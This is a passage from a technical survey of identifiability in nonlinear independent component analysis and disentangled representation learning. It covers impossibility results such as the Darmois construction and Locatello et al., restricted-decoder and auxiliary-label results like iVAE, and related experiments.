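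For a small example, suppose an exam has two halves, and students' marks z₁ and z₂ on them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The teacher records the total x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and the second mark x₂ = z₂. Then z̃₁ is the share of students with a lower total, and z̃₂ is the student's rank by second mark among students with the same total. For totals up to 1 the formulas are

z̃₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and z̃₂ = z₂/(z₁ + z₂).

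When z₁ + z₂ > 1, z̃₁ = 1 − (2 − z₁ − z₂)²/2 and z̃₂ = (1 − z₁)/(2 − z₁ − z₂).

| True marks (z₁, z₂) | Recorded (x₁, x₂) | Learned latents (z̃₁, z̃₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.08, 0.50) |
| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.32, 0.25) |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.32, 0.75) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.68, 0.50) |

Starting from the first row, raising either mark alone changes both learned latents. Students who did well on opposite halves get the same z̃₁. Yet z̃₁ and z̃₂ are exactly independent over all students, and the matching decoder reproduces the records perfectly.

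The result depends on the order of the variables. If the teacher starts with x₂, the first learned latent is z₂, and the second is P(X₁ ≤ x₁ | X₂ = x₂) = x₁ − z₂ = z₁. This encoder recovers both marks, but the records give no reason to prefer it to the other encoder. Since the first learned latent is always a function of one observed variable, any observed variable can count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that applying any invertible linear map to the observations first generally gives yet another solution.

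They also report a counting argument by Lin that may explain why linear decoders avoid the problem. Near any one point, a decoder with two latents behaves like a matrix with four entries, two of which only set the scales. Independence gives roughly one equation per point for the other two. A linear decoder has the same matrix everywhere, so two points can supply enough equations, but a nonlinear decoder's matrix changes from point to point, which leaves one entry undetermined at each.

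The Darmois construction works whether or not independent latents generated the data, as Gresele and colleagues point out, so finding independent latents is no evidence that the true ones were independent. The construction also extends the rotation argument to dependent priors. Gresele (2023), in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, uses it to turn the latents into independent Gaussians, rotates them, and then undoes the construction. The result has the same distribution as the original latents but mixes them. With two or more continuous latents and an unrestricted decoder, no prior is enough by itself to identify the decoder, although fixing the prior was enough in the three-colour example, where only six bijections existed.

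### Locatello and colleagues' study

For nearly twenty years these results mainly concerned signal processing. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers began training variational autoencoders to find disentangled representations, in which each learned latent follows one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. Their methods used no labels and pushed the learned latents towards independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this approach cannot work for arbitrary models.

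Locatello and colleagues prove that, for any prior with a density and at least two independent latents, infinitely many bijections leave the prior unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. The proof follows the three-step recipe above, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. If a method finds latents that are disentangled with respect to one model, they are entangled with respect to an equivalent one, and the observations can't determine which model is true. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier results and present the explicit, completely entangled alternative as their main novelty. They conclude that a method can succeed only if it has inductive biases (built-in preferences) that suit the data.

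They then tested how well the inductive biases of existing methods worked in practice. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths for each method, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets with known factors. All models used the same architecture and optimiser, and ten latents. They measured disentanglement with six published scores, which compare the learned latents with the known factors.

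- **Seeds and settings.** The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average, and the method together with the penalty strength explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random seed. A good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good setting.
- **Choosing a model without labels.** Reconstruction error, the training objective and other quantities that need no labels had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores.
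- **Independence.** Most methods made the randomly sampled latents uncorrelated, as intended. The mean values that researchers actually use as the representation stayed correlated, except with one method that penalises this directly.
- **Usefulness.** Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. Locatello and colleagues advise caution here, since few of their models were well disentangled.

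They also checked whether settings chosen with labels on one data set carry over to another. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model. Choosing settings at random would score about 50 per cent.

| | Same data set, new seed | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different disentanglement score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

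The scores are imperfect, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports systematic differences between them. Still, the large effect of the seed suggests that many runs of the same method did not agree even up to componentwise maps. This disagreement is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment does not show that non-identifiability caused it, because imperfect optimisation could also make runs differ.

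### Why disentanglement sometimes works

Variational autoencoders do often find recognisable factors, so their training must favour some of the equivalent decoders over others. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies, including Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), which found that training favours decoders whose partial derivatives with respect to different latents are perpendicular. They add that this preference has helped disentanglement in experiments.

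The preference comes from a simplification in the encoder. Given an observation, the model is uncertain about the latents, and near any point this uncertainty is roughly Gaussian with inverse covariance

Λ = I + JᵀJ/σ²,

where J is the decoder's matrix of partial derivatives and σ² is the variance of the observation noise. The usual encoder outputs only one variance per latent, so it can represent Λ exactly only if Λ is diagonal, which means that the columns of J are perpendicular. Otherwise the training objective falls short of the log-likelihood by at least ½(Σ log Λ_jj − log det Λ).

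Suppose σ = 1 and the columns of J are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. Then Λ = [[10, 0], [0, 2]] and the shortfall can be zero. Rotating the latents by 45° leaves the likelihood unchanged but gives Λ = [[6, 4], [4, 6]], with a shortfall of ½·log(36/20) ≈ 0.29 per observation. The training objective therefore favors the unrotated decoder, even though both decoders fit the data equally well. If both columns have the same length, however, every rotation gives a diagonal Λ and the objective favors none of them.

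This preference helps when the true factors also change the pixels in perpendicular directions. Moving a symmetric shape sideways on a plain background and enlarging it do this. Moving a round shape horizontally and vertically does too, but the two changes are equal in size, so the objective does not locally favor these axes over the diagonals. Gresele and colleagues explicitly assumed that the true decoder has perpendicular derivatives, an assumption intended to exclude both the rotated-Gaussian map and the Darmois construction.

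### Can training rule out the wrong decoders?

The impossibility results assume that the learner can choose any smooth decoder. A real network has a limited size, and gradient descent tends to find simple functions. A decoder that first has to untwist a spiral is usually more complicated than one that doesn't, so perhaps training never reaches the equivalent decoders even though they exist.

An experiment in the textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues supports this reply. A randomly initialised network mixed eight independent sources into 20 noisy signals. Linear independent component analysis recovered the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels. A nonlinear method that penalises complicated models reached 17.3 decibels, and its outputs closely followed the true sources. But the conditions favoured the nonlinear method, since the number of sources was known and a small network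 had generated the data.

To turn the reply into a guarantee, one would first have to show that training reaches only decoders that agree up to componentwise maps. Limiting how steep or complicated a decoder can be is not enough. If the true decoder g is strictly below a limit on steepness, so is g∘a⁻¹ when h is small and smooth enough. Training would have to strictly favor one decoder over the equivalent ones, however close they are to it.

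The preferred decoder would also have to be the true one. In the exam example, a preference for simplicity picks the linear decoder and recovers the two marks. Now suppose the true latents are the two ranks, and the teacher's records come from the more complicated Darmois decoder. The records have the same distribution as before, so the learner again picks the linear decoder, this time wrongly. Training could be consistent across seeds and still fail in this way. An argument for preferring simplicity therefore has to include a reason to think that the process behind the data is simple in the same sense.

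Finally, the guarantee would have to cover finite data and imperfect optimisation. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) studies an easier problem, in which auxiliary labels make the latents identifiable. Its theory predicts that the best-fitting encoder's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of samples. Jiang tested 15 configurations with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The one singled out as progress had an exponent of only −0.0014, so the error barely fell as n grew. Jiang attributes the gap to optimisation, because the theory held in diagnostic experiments under favourable conditions.

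## Autoencoders with restricted decoders

The impossibility results for nonlinear decoders depend on a very rich decoder class. A smaller class shrinks the set A(F) in Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem. Several restrictions leave only affine maps or a subset of them, without labels and often without assuming that the latents are independent.

### Polynomial decoders

Suppose that every observed quantity is a polynomial in the latents, of degree at most p. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan et al., 2022) proved that an autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the same degree recovers the latents up to an affine map if it reconstructs the data perfectly. The result requires the coefficient matrix G, which has one row per observed quantity and one column per monomial, to have linearly independent columns. The true and learned latents must also each fill some region of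 the latent space, but the prior is otherwise unrestricted.

One latent and degree 2 are enough to see why. If H contains the coefficients of the learned decoder, perfect reconstruction means

H·(1, z̃, z̃²)ᵀ = G·(1, z, z²)ᵀ.

The right-hand side spans three dimensions, so the three columns of H are linearly independent too. Solving for z̃ and z̃² shows that both are polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If z̃ had degree 2, z̃² would have degree 4, so z̃ has degree at most 1 and can be written as z̃ = az + c.

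The argument depends on knowing the degree. For example, the map (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) has a polynomial inverse, and to undo it the learned decoder has to replace z₂² by (z̃₂ − z̃₁²)², which has degree 4. A learner that allows degree 4 when the true degree is 2 can therefore end up with this mixture. The condition on G also requires at least as many observed quantities as monomials (286 for ten latents and degree 3), though sparse polynomials need fewer.

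Experiments can reduce the affine family further. A do-intervention sets one latent to a fixed value and lets the others vary. Suppose an image shows two balls in a box, and the position of ball 1 influences the position of ball 2. An experimenter could hold ball 2 at one height and take more images. The training data identify which images come from the experiment, but not which latent was fixed or at what value. The only added constraint is that one learned latent, z̃ₖ, must be constant on those images.

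By the affine result, z̃ₖ = c·z_rest + e·zᵢ + b, where zᵢ is the fixed latent and z_rest contains the others. On the experimental images both z̃ₖ and zᵢ are constant, so c·z_rest is constant. If the other latents still vary in every direction, c must be zero, and z̃ₖ = e·zᵢ + b. With one such experiment for each latent, the encoder recovers the latents up to permutation, scaling and shift. Selecting ordinary images that share one background colour also counts as an intervention, provided the other latents still vary freely.

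When the decoder is not polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues need many interventions on each latent, at different values, to recover it approximately up to an invertible function. Milder interventions, which only make a latent's range independent of the latents that influence it, leave that latent mixed with a few others.

The shape of the latent range can also replace the experiments. If the latents fill a rectangle, meaning each can take any value in its range regardless of the others, the learner can require its own latents to fill one too. An affine map from one upright rectangle to another can only permute, scale and shift the axes, whereas a 45° rotation tilts the rectangle. The latents may be correlated within the rectangle. Gaussian latents fill the whole plane, so their range does not rule out rotations.

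### Piecewise-affine decoders

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, t). Such a network divides the latent space into polyhedra and applies an affine map on each. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, combine such a decoder with a Gaussian mixture prior. The learner does not know the number of components or their parameters. If the decoder is continuous and injective, the latents are identifiable up to affine maps.

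For mixtures without flat components, a short argument gives the reason:

1. Choose a small region of observations where the true and the learned decoder each use one affine rule. In both models, the density there is that of an affinely transformed Gaussian mixture. Gaussian mixtures are analytic, so if two of them agree on a small region they agree everywhere. An affine map therefore carries the true prior to the learned one.
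2. Undo that map, so that both models have the same prior P. The remaining indeterminacy map a is piecewise affine, and by the same reasoning each of its rules preserves P when applied to the whole space.
3. A rule that preserves P also preserves its covariance, so it is rigid once the latents are rescaled to have covariance I. Two rigid maps that agree on the wall between two pieces are either equal or mirror images of each other. Mirror images would fold the space along the wall, which is impossible because a is injective. So all the pieces follow one affine rule.

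The latent variables remain ambiguous up to affine maps, because these maps turn one Gaussian mixture into another and leave the decoder piecewise affine. If the prior is fixed as a single standard Gaussian, they are ambiguous only up to orthogonal maps.

The third step fails without continuity. Let z have a standard Gaussian prior, and let a(z) = −z when |z| < 1 and a(z) = z otherwise. This piecewise-affine bijection preserves the prior but isn't affine. Injectivity matters as well. Take two equal mixtures of Gaussians, all with the same variance, one centred at −2, −1 and 3 and the other at −2, 1 and 3. If the decoder is |z|, both mixtures produce the same distribution of observations. The gaps between the centres are 1 and 4 in the first mixture and 3 and 2 in the second, so no affine map relates the two.

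Kivva and colleagues reduce affine maps to permutation, scaling and shift by assuming that the latents are independent within each component and that the ratio of variances between two of the components is different for each latent. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the diagonal covariance matrices of these two components. If AΣ₁Aᵀ and AΣ₂Aᵀ are also diagonal, then so is AΣ₁Σ₂⁻¹A⁻¹. Since Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ is diagonal with distinct entries, A can only permute and scale the axes. Variances (1, 1) and (4, 9) satisfy the condition, but (1, 1) and (4, 4) do not, because any rotation leaves both covariance matrices unchanged.

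Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, drops both continuity and injectivity, for decoders with as many observed quantities as latents. Consider the decoder that maps z to z when z ≥ 0 and to 1 − z when z < 0. Observations between 0 and 1 come from the first rule, and observations above 1 may come from either. Wu proves that the prior and the decoder are identifiable up to one affine map under three conditions:

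- Each pair of an affine rule and a mixture component produces a different Gaussian among the observations. Components centred at −2 and 3 with equal variance would violate this here, because the rule 1 − z exchanges them.
- Every rule has a border in the observation space at which it alone starts or stops contributing. Here these borders are at 0 for the first rule and at 1 for the second. With |z|, both rules start at 0, so the condition fails.
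- No affine map except the identity preserves the prior. This excludes a single Gaussian.

The true model has to satisfy all three conditions, but the learned model has to satisfy only the first. When several latents can produce the same observation, no encoder can determine which one did, but the probabilities of the candidates are identifiable up to the affine map.

If the parameters of the rules and the mixture are drawn at random without constraints, all three conditions hold with probability one. For continuous decoders, which include ordinary ReLU networks, Wu only conjectures that the second condition holds with probability one. A nearly symmetric prior also makes the true decoder hard to identify in practice. In a one-dimensional test, the number of samples needed to tell the true decoder from a competitor rose from 29 to 29,211 as the prior approached symmetry.

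### Smooth decoders and kinked priors

Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, reverse these roles by putting the kinks in the prior and using a real-analytic decoder with a real-analytic inverse. The latents are independent and share one known density whose logarithm has at least one kink, meaning an abrupt change of slope. The Laplace density, proportional to exp(−|z|), has one at 0. The model then recovers the latents up to a signed permutation, together with a shift if the density is not centred at 0.

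The proof is short for two Laplace latents. Let a = (a₁, a₂) be an indeterminacy map. Since it preserves the prior,

|a₁(z)| + |a₂(z)| − |z₁| − |z₂| = log|det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of a. The right-hand side is analytic, so it has no kinks. On the left, the kink of |z₁| along the line z₁ = 0 has to cancel against a kink of |a₁| or |a₂|, and so one of these functions, say a₁, is zero on that line. Likewise a₂ is zero where z₂ = 0. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ have the same signs as z₁ and z₂. The left-hand side is then

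- a₁ + a₂ − z₁ − z₂ where both latents are positive, and
- −a₁ + a₂ + z₁ − z₂ where z₁ is negative and z₂ positive.

Both expressions are analytic and agree on some region, so they are equal everywhere. Subtracting one from the other gives a₁ = z₁, and the same comparison for z₂ gives a₂ = z₂. The other choices of signs and order give the other signed permutations.

Both assumptions are necessary. The rotated-Gaussian map for Laplace latents has kinks, so the proof excludes it only because the decoder is analytic. If the latents are Gaussian, an analytic decoder is not enough, because rotating each point by an angle r², where r is its distance from the origin, is analytic and preserves the latent distribution.

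The guarantee depends on a kink in the latent density, which no finite data set can confirm. Replacing |z| in the Laplace density with √(z² + 0.0001) changes that term by at most 0.01 but removes the kink. The rotated-Gaussian maps for the new density are analytic, so all the old ambiguity returns. Manring and Huang acknowledge a related problem, which is that analytic networks can approximate almost any function on a bounded region, including the counterexamples, so some latents with a bounded range are identifiable in theory but not in practice. They expect larger kinks to make recovery easier, and their method found several interpretable factors in photographs of faces.

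Piecewise-affine decoders have the same weakness, since a ReLU network with enough pieces can approximate the distance-dependent rotation as closely as desired. A guarantee for approximate fits has to limit the complexity of the decoder. Wu proves that within a class of limited complexity, where every condition holds with some margin, close distributions of observations imply close decoders, up to an orthogonal map, but does not quantify how close.

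### Decoders with perpendicular derivatives

In independent mechanism analysis, Gresele and colleagues showed that requiring the decoder's partial derivatives to be perpendicular excludes the known counterexamples in particular settings. They did not show that it excludes every map that mixes the latents. Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for a narrower class, the conformal decoders, which stretch all directions equally at each point. Identifiability for all decoders with perpendicular derivatives remained open.

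Perpendicular derivatives alone are not enough to identify the latent variables. The position of a ball on a field can be described by Cartesian coordinates or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both descriptions have perpendicular derivatives, and the map between them mixes the coordinates. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent, but distance and direction are not.

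Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) use this example to motivate two results in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They state that decoders with perpendicular derivatives are identifiable up to componentwise maps if the latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian. For dependent latents, they replace independence with the requirement that every combination of latent values can occur. On the rectangular field, this requirement again selects the Cartesian coordinates, but on the bend of a running track it selects distance from the centre and angle. The recovered latents therefore depend on which positions the data cover.

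The theorems require more than the abstract suggests. The decoders must also be real-analytic and well behaved up to the edge of the latent range. A further condition applies to every pair of decoders in the class that produce the same observations. At each point, a decoder's normalised derivatives are perpendicular unit vectors, and a rotation or reflection R relates one decoder's vectors to the other's. If R doesn't change when either latent varies alone, it must not change when they vary together. A rotation by the angle z₁z₂ violates this at the origin, since the angle is zero along both axes but not between them.

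When every combination of latent values can occur, the latent range is a cube after a componentwise map, and the indeterminacy map takes faces to faces and edges to edges. R is therefore a constant signed permutation along every edge. This makes R constant in each coordinate direction at a corner, but the proof needs the extra condition to extend this to the interior. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect belonging to a group of latents jointly, but to none of them alone, contradicts the idea of separate factors. However, the condition concerns all pairs of candidate decoders, so nobody can check it by examining only the true decoder. Whether perpendicular derivatives are enough without it is still an open question.

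In their experiments, they enforced only the perpendicularity, through a penalty, and still got good results. They trained 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine latents, generated by decoders whose derivatives were perpendicular by construction. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those trained without the penalty failed to recover the latents, while those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, for both independent and dependent latents.

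They also tested whether variational autoencoders disentangle factors because their encoders output one variance per latent. Replacing this encoder distribution with a more flexible one, without changing the prior or architecture, lowered the ten-seed average of a standard disentanglement score from 0.19 to 0.10 on images of simple two-dimensional shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of three-dimensional ones.

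### Near-isometric decoders

All the results so far assume that the decoder satisfies its restriction exactly. Nelson and colleagues use a restriction whose strength depends on a parameter L. A decoder is locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if a small step of length s in the latent space changes the output by at least s/(1 + L) and at most (1 + L)s. When L = 0, the decoder is an isometry, which preserves lengths.

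Their first theorem compares two trained models. It assumes that every optimal model computes the same function from input to output, which need not be perfect reconstruction. For example, an autoencoder that has to fill in hidden parts of an image learns the average of the possible completions. The decoders must be smooth and injective, and the latents of each model must fill a convex region, of diameter Δ. Then two optimal encoders agree up to a rigid map (a rotation or reflection plus a shift), with an error of at most

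ε = c_D·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c_D depends only on the number of latents D. The proof has three steps:

1. Since the two models give the same output, the map T = g̃⁻¹∘g turns the latents of one into the latents of the other. Each decoder changes lengths by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L².
2. Because the latent regions are convex, this bound for small steps extends to any two points. T therefore changes any distance by at most (2L + L²)Δ.
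3. A theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001) states that a map that nearly preserves all distances lies close to an exact isometry, with an error proportional to the square root of the distortion. Exact isometries of Euclidean space are rigid.

Rigid maps cannot be removed in this way, because rotating the latents before decoding leaves the bi-Lipschitz constant unchanged.

The bound is very loose. For three latents c_D is about 18.8, so at L = 0.01 the bound on the error is 2.7Δ, which is more than the diameter of the latent space. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1Δ would require an L of about 0.000014. The theorem explains why rigid maps are the right family, but it gives no useful error bound for a realistic network.

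### A moving square

Images of a moving square show when a decoder is nearly isometric. Each image is a function on the plane that is 1 inside a white square and 0 elsewhere. The square has half-side r, and its centre is at horizontal position p. The distance between two images is the square root of the integral of their squared difference.

Moving a black shape a small distance t to the right on a white background turns a strip of width t and height 2r white on the left and an equal strip black on the right. The squared distance between the two images is 4rt, so the distance is 2√(rt). A move one hundredth as long still changes the image by one tenth of that distance. The ratio of image distance to t therefore grows without bound as t shrinks, so the map from position to image is not bi-Lipschitz.

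Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem by blurring the images slightly. If φ is the density of a Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ, the brightness of the blurred image changes at the rate φ(x − p − r) near the right edge and −φ(x − p + r) near the left edge. The integral of φ² is 1/(2√π·σ), and each edge has height 2r, so the two edges together give

‖∂f/∂p‖² ≈ 2r/(√π·σ).

Equal changes in p cover equal distances along the set of images, whatever the starting value of p, so with a suitable unit for p the decoder is an isometry.

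If the size varies too, all four edges move outwards as r grows, so ‖∂f/∂r‖² ≈ 4r/(√π·σ), twice the value for moving the square. The two derivatives are perpendicular because both changes brighten the image at the right edge, while at the left edge moving darkens it and growing brightens it, so the products cancel. Measuring size as √2·r makes the two stretches equal at every point. The decoder is then conformal, but it isn't an isometry because the stretch is proportional to √r. If the largest square is twice the size of the smallest, the best choice of units gives 1 + L = 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19. The theorem applies, but c_D is above 2.5 for two latents, so the error bound exceeds 1.6Δ.

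### From rigid maps to the true latents

The second theorem uses linear independent component analysis (ICA) to remove the rotation. ICA first whitens the learned latents, transforming them linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then rotates them to maximise a contrast function, such as one based on kurtosis. If two encoders agree up to an invertible linear map with error ε, then after this processing they agree up to signed permutations with error Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε.

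The contrast function must have a clear maximum, unique up to signed permutations, which rules out Gaussian latents. A small disturbance of the latents then moves this maximum only slightly. The latents need not be independent, but if they are not, the axes are only a shared convention, like the varimax axes of Gaussian factors.

Recovering the true latents takes more, and the third theorem adds the following assumptions:

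- The autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly.
- The true decoder is itself nearly isometric.
- The true latents are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The true encoder can then replace one of the two trained encoders in the earlier proofs, so the learned latents match the true ones up to signed permutations and a small error. The condition on the true decoder matters most. If the position of the square were the cube of the true latent w, the decoder would hardly respond to changes in w near 0, so it would not be near-isometric. Every training run would then recover the position rather than w.

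### Experiments with near-isometric autoencoders

To control L, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with two latents on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Every layer had orthogonal weights, and the activation functions multiplied negative inputs by a slope α between 0 and 1. The decoder's bi-Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and 1.4 for α = 0.9. Nelson and colleagues excluded 11 of the 60 runs because of poor reconstruction. In the rest, the error after the best rigid alignment of each pair fell towards zero as the measured L did, roughly along a curve of the predicted shape. The small error near L = 0 is unsurprising, since α = 1 gives a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder columns of length 1, and squared error alone already determines its latents up to rotation, so the experiment is informative about how the error changes as the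 network becomes less linear.

They then tested whether an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis recovers known factors. Three of the four data sets contain rendered scenes of simple shapes (Shapes3D), a living room (Falcor3D) and a kitchen (Isaac3D), and the fourth contains photographs of a robot (MPI3D). The table gives the modularity score, which measures how close each learned latent comes to encoding only one factor.

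| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| QLAE (discrete latents) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Rotating the latents raised the plain autoencoder's score a lot on three data sets and hardly at all on the photographs. Of the methods with continuous latents, the combination was clearly best only on Shapes3D. Its lead over BioAE on Isaac3D was far smaller than its standard error of 0.17, and β-TCVAE was ahead on MPI3D. QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete latents, scored higher on all four data sets, but Nelson and colleagues include it only in their appendix. The appendix figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison, where the combination ties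 with β-VAE on Falcor3D. On compactness, which measures whether each factor is encoded in a single latent, β-VAE and β-TCVAE were better on every data set.

The comparison with theory is limited because the autoencoders had twice as many latents as factors, which left many latents inactive, and because Nelson and colleagues skipped the whitening that their theorem requires. Following earlier work, they also used the known factors to choose the weight decay and training step, so the scores show what each method can achieve under the best settings.

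The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of microscope images of cells. Images from different plates differ for technical reasons unrelated to biology. Classifiers were trained on some plates and tested on others to predict from the latents whether the cells had undergone a particular genetic change. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one, averaged over the test splits.

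| Gene | Original latents | Whitened | Whitened + random rotation | Whitened + ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.706 |

Independent component analysis gave the best score for all six genes, although whitening alone accounted for more than half of the gain in each case. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one latent at a time, so they benefit when the useful information lies along a few axes. With independent component analysis, the most useful quarter of the latents gave a score 39 per cent higher than the rest, compared with 16 per cent for the original latents.

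This is good evidence that the chosen axes are useful for prediction on new plates. It doesn't test the third theorem, because nobody knows the true latents of these images, and an autoencoder that has to guess hidden parts of an image cannot reconstruct it perfectly.

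## Labelled environments, frozen priors and triangular decoders

One can narrow the ambiguity by restricting the decoder, or by allowing any injective decoder and using extra information about each observation. Suppose photographs of an object come from several rooms, and a label u records the room. The object's position z₁ and size z₂ follow a different distribution in each room, but the camera works the same way everywhere, so one decoder produces all the photographs. A learned decoder then has to fit every room with the same latents.

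Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) on this idea. The label can also be a time segment, a class or an earlier observation. Under fairly mild conditions, the latents are identifiable up to permutations and componentwise maps. Narrowing this to a single decoder requires fixing either the priors or the form of the decoder in advance.

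### Why labels leave a linear map

iVAE assumes that the prior for each label belongs to an exponential family:

p(z | u) = m(z)·exp(λ(u)·T(z) − ψ(u)).

Here T(z) is a list of K functions of the latents, called sufficient statistics. The label changes only their weights λ(u) and the constant ψ(u), which makes the density integrate to 1. For one Gaussian latent with variance 1 and mean μ, the statistic is z and its weight is μ. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², the statistic is z² and its weight is −1/(2σ²). If both the mean and the variance change, there are two statistics, z and z².

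Suppose that a learned model with its own λ̃ and T̃ fits the data from every room perfectly. Four steps show how its latents relate to the true ones:

1. The indeterminacy map a carries each room's true prior to the learned prior for the same room, so p(z | u) = p̃(a(z) | u)·|det J(z)|, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of a.
2. The factor |det J(z)| is the same in every room. Dividing by the same equation for a reference room u₀ removes it, along with m and its learned counterpart.
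3. Taking logarithms gives (λ(u) − λ(u₀))·T(z) = (λ̃(u) − λ̃(u₀))·T̃(a(z)) + a constant.
4. K further rooms give K such equations, which together read LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(a(z)) + b. The columns of L and L̃ are the differences in weights. If L is invertible, then T(z) = B·T̃(a(z)) + c for some matrix B and vector c.

B is also invertible if no statistic is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. So K + 1 labels are enough to determine the statistics up to an affine map. Xi and Bloem-Reddy later showed that this result needs neither a differentiable decoder nor independent latents, because it follows from the exponential form of the priors alone.

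The labels must change the priors in K independent ways, and having many labels doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there are a hundred rooms, and in each one both latents have mean 0 and equal variances. Every difference in weights is then a multiple of (1, 1), so the data determine only z₁² + z₂² and can't rule out any rotation of the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues note that such coincidences have probability zero if the weights vary randomly and independently.

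### From linear maps to permutations

The linear map relates the statistics, so what it implies for the latents depends on which statistics they are. For example, two latents might be independent Gaussians within each room.

When only the means change, the statistics are the latents themselves, so a is affine. If all the variances are 1, a is an orthogonal map plus a shift, and no map of this kind can be ruled out. For example, if the true means in three rooms are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a model that has rotated the latents by 45° learns the means (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) and fits equally well.

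**Only the variances change.** The statistics are z₁² and z₂², and the learned squares are an affine function of the true ones. The true squares can be any pair of non-negative numbers, and so can the learned squares, because a is a bijection. The affine function therefore maps a quadrant of the plane onto itself, so it can only scale the two axes and perhaps swap them. If a is continuous, it must then be a permutation with scaling.

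When both change, z̃₁ and z̃₁² are each a weighted sum of z₁, z₂, z₁² and z₂², plus a constant. If z̃₁ contained a squared term, z̃₁² would have degree 4, so z̃₁ = αz₁ + βz₂ + γ. Its square contains the term 2αβz₁z₂, which is not among the statistics, so α or β is zero. Each learned latent is therefore a true latent, rescaled and shifted.

| What the label changes, for n independent Gaussian latents | Labels that suffice | Maps that remain |
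|---|---|---|
| Means, with every variance fixed at 1 | n + 1 | Orthogonal, plus a shift |
| Variances, with every mean fixed at 0 | n + 1 | Permutation with scaling |
| Means and variances | 2n + 1 | Permutation with scaling, plus a shift |

Khemakhem and colleagues prove more general versions, in which the algorithm can also learn the statistics. With two or more statistics per latent, the statistics and the decoder need only be smooth. With one, the statistic must not be monotonic, which allows z² but not z. The latents are then recovered up to a permutation and a componentwise map. They list exponentially distributed latents as an exception, along with Gaussians with changing means. But exponential latents are never negative, so the quadrant argument applies to them and leaves only permutations with scaling.

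Independence within each room matters in the third case. If the correlation between position and size could also vary from room to room, z₁z₂ would be one of the statistics, and no affine map would be ruled out. Dideriksen, Derosche and Tan (2022) argue in *iVAE-GAN* that nobody knows whether unobserved latents are independent given the label. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the application.

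The labels must also be observed. The Gaussian mixture priors of the previous section are the unlabelled counterpart. Wu notes that two mixture components are generally enough in that setting, but the decoder must be piecewise affine.

### The simulations of 2019

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data with known latents. They divided a time series into 40 segments of 1,000 samples and used the segment number as the label. The variances of five Gaussian latents changed from segment to segment, and a randomly initialised neural network mixed the latents into five observed variables. They scored each model by pairing each true latent with a learned one and averaging the correlations. iVAE scored above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement scored far lower, as expected, because they had no access to the labels.

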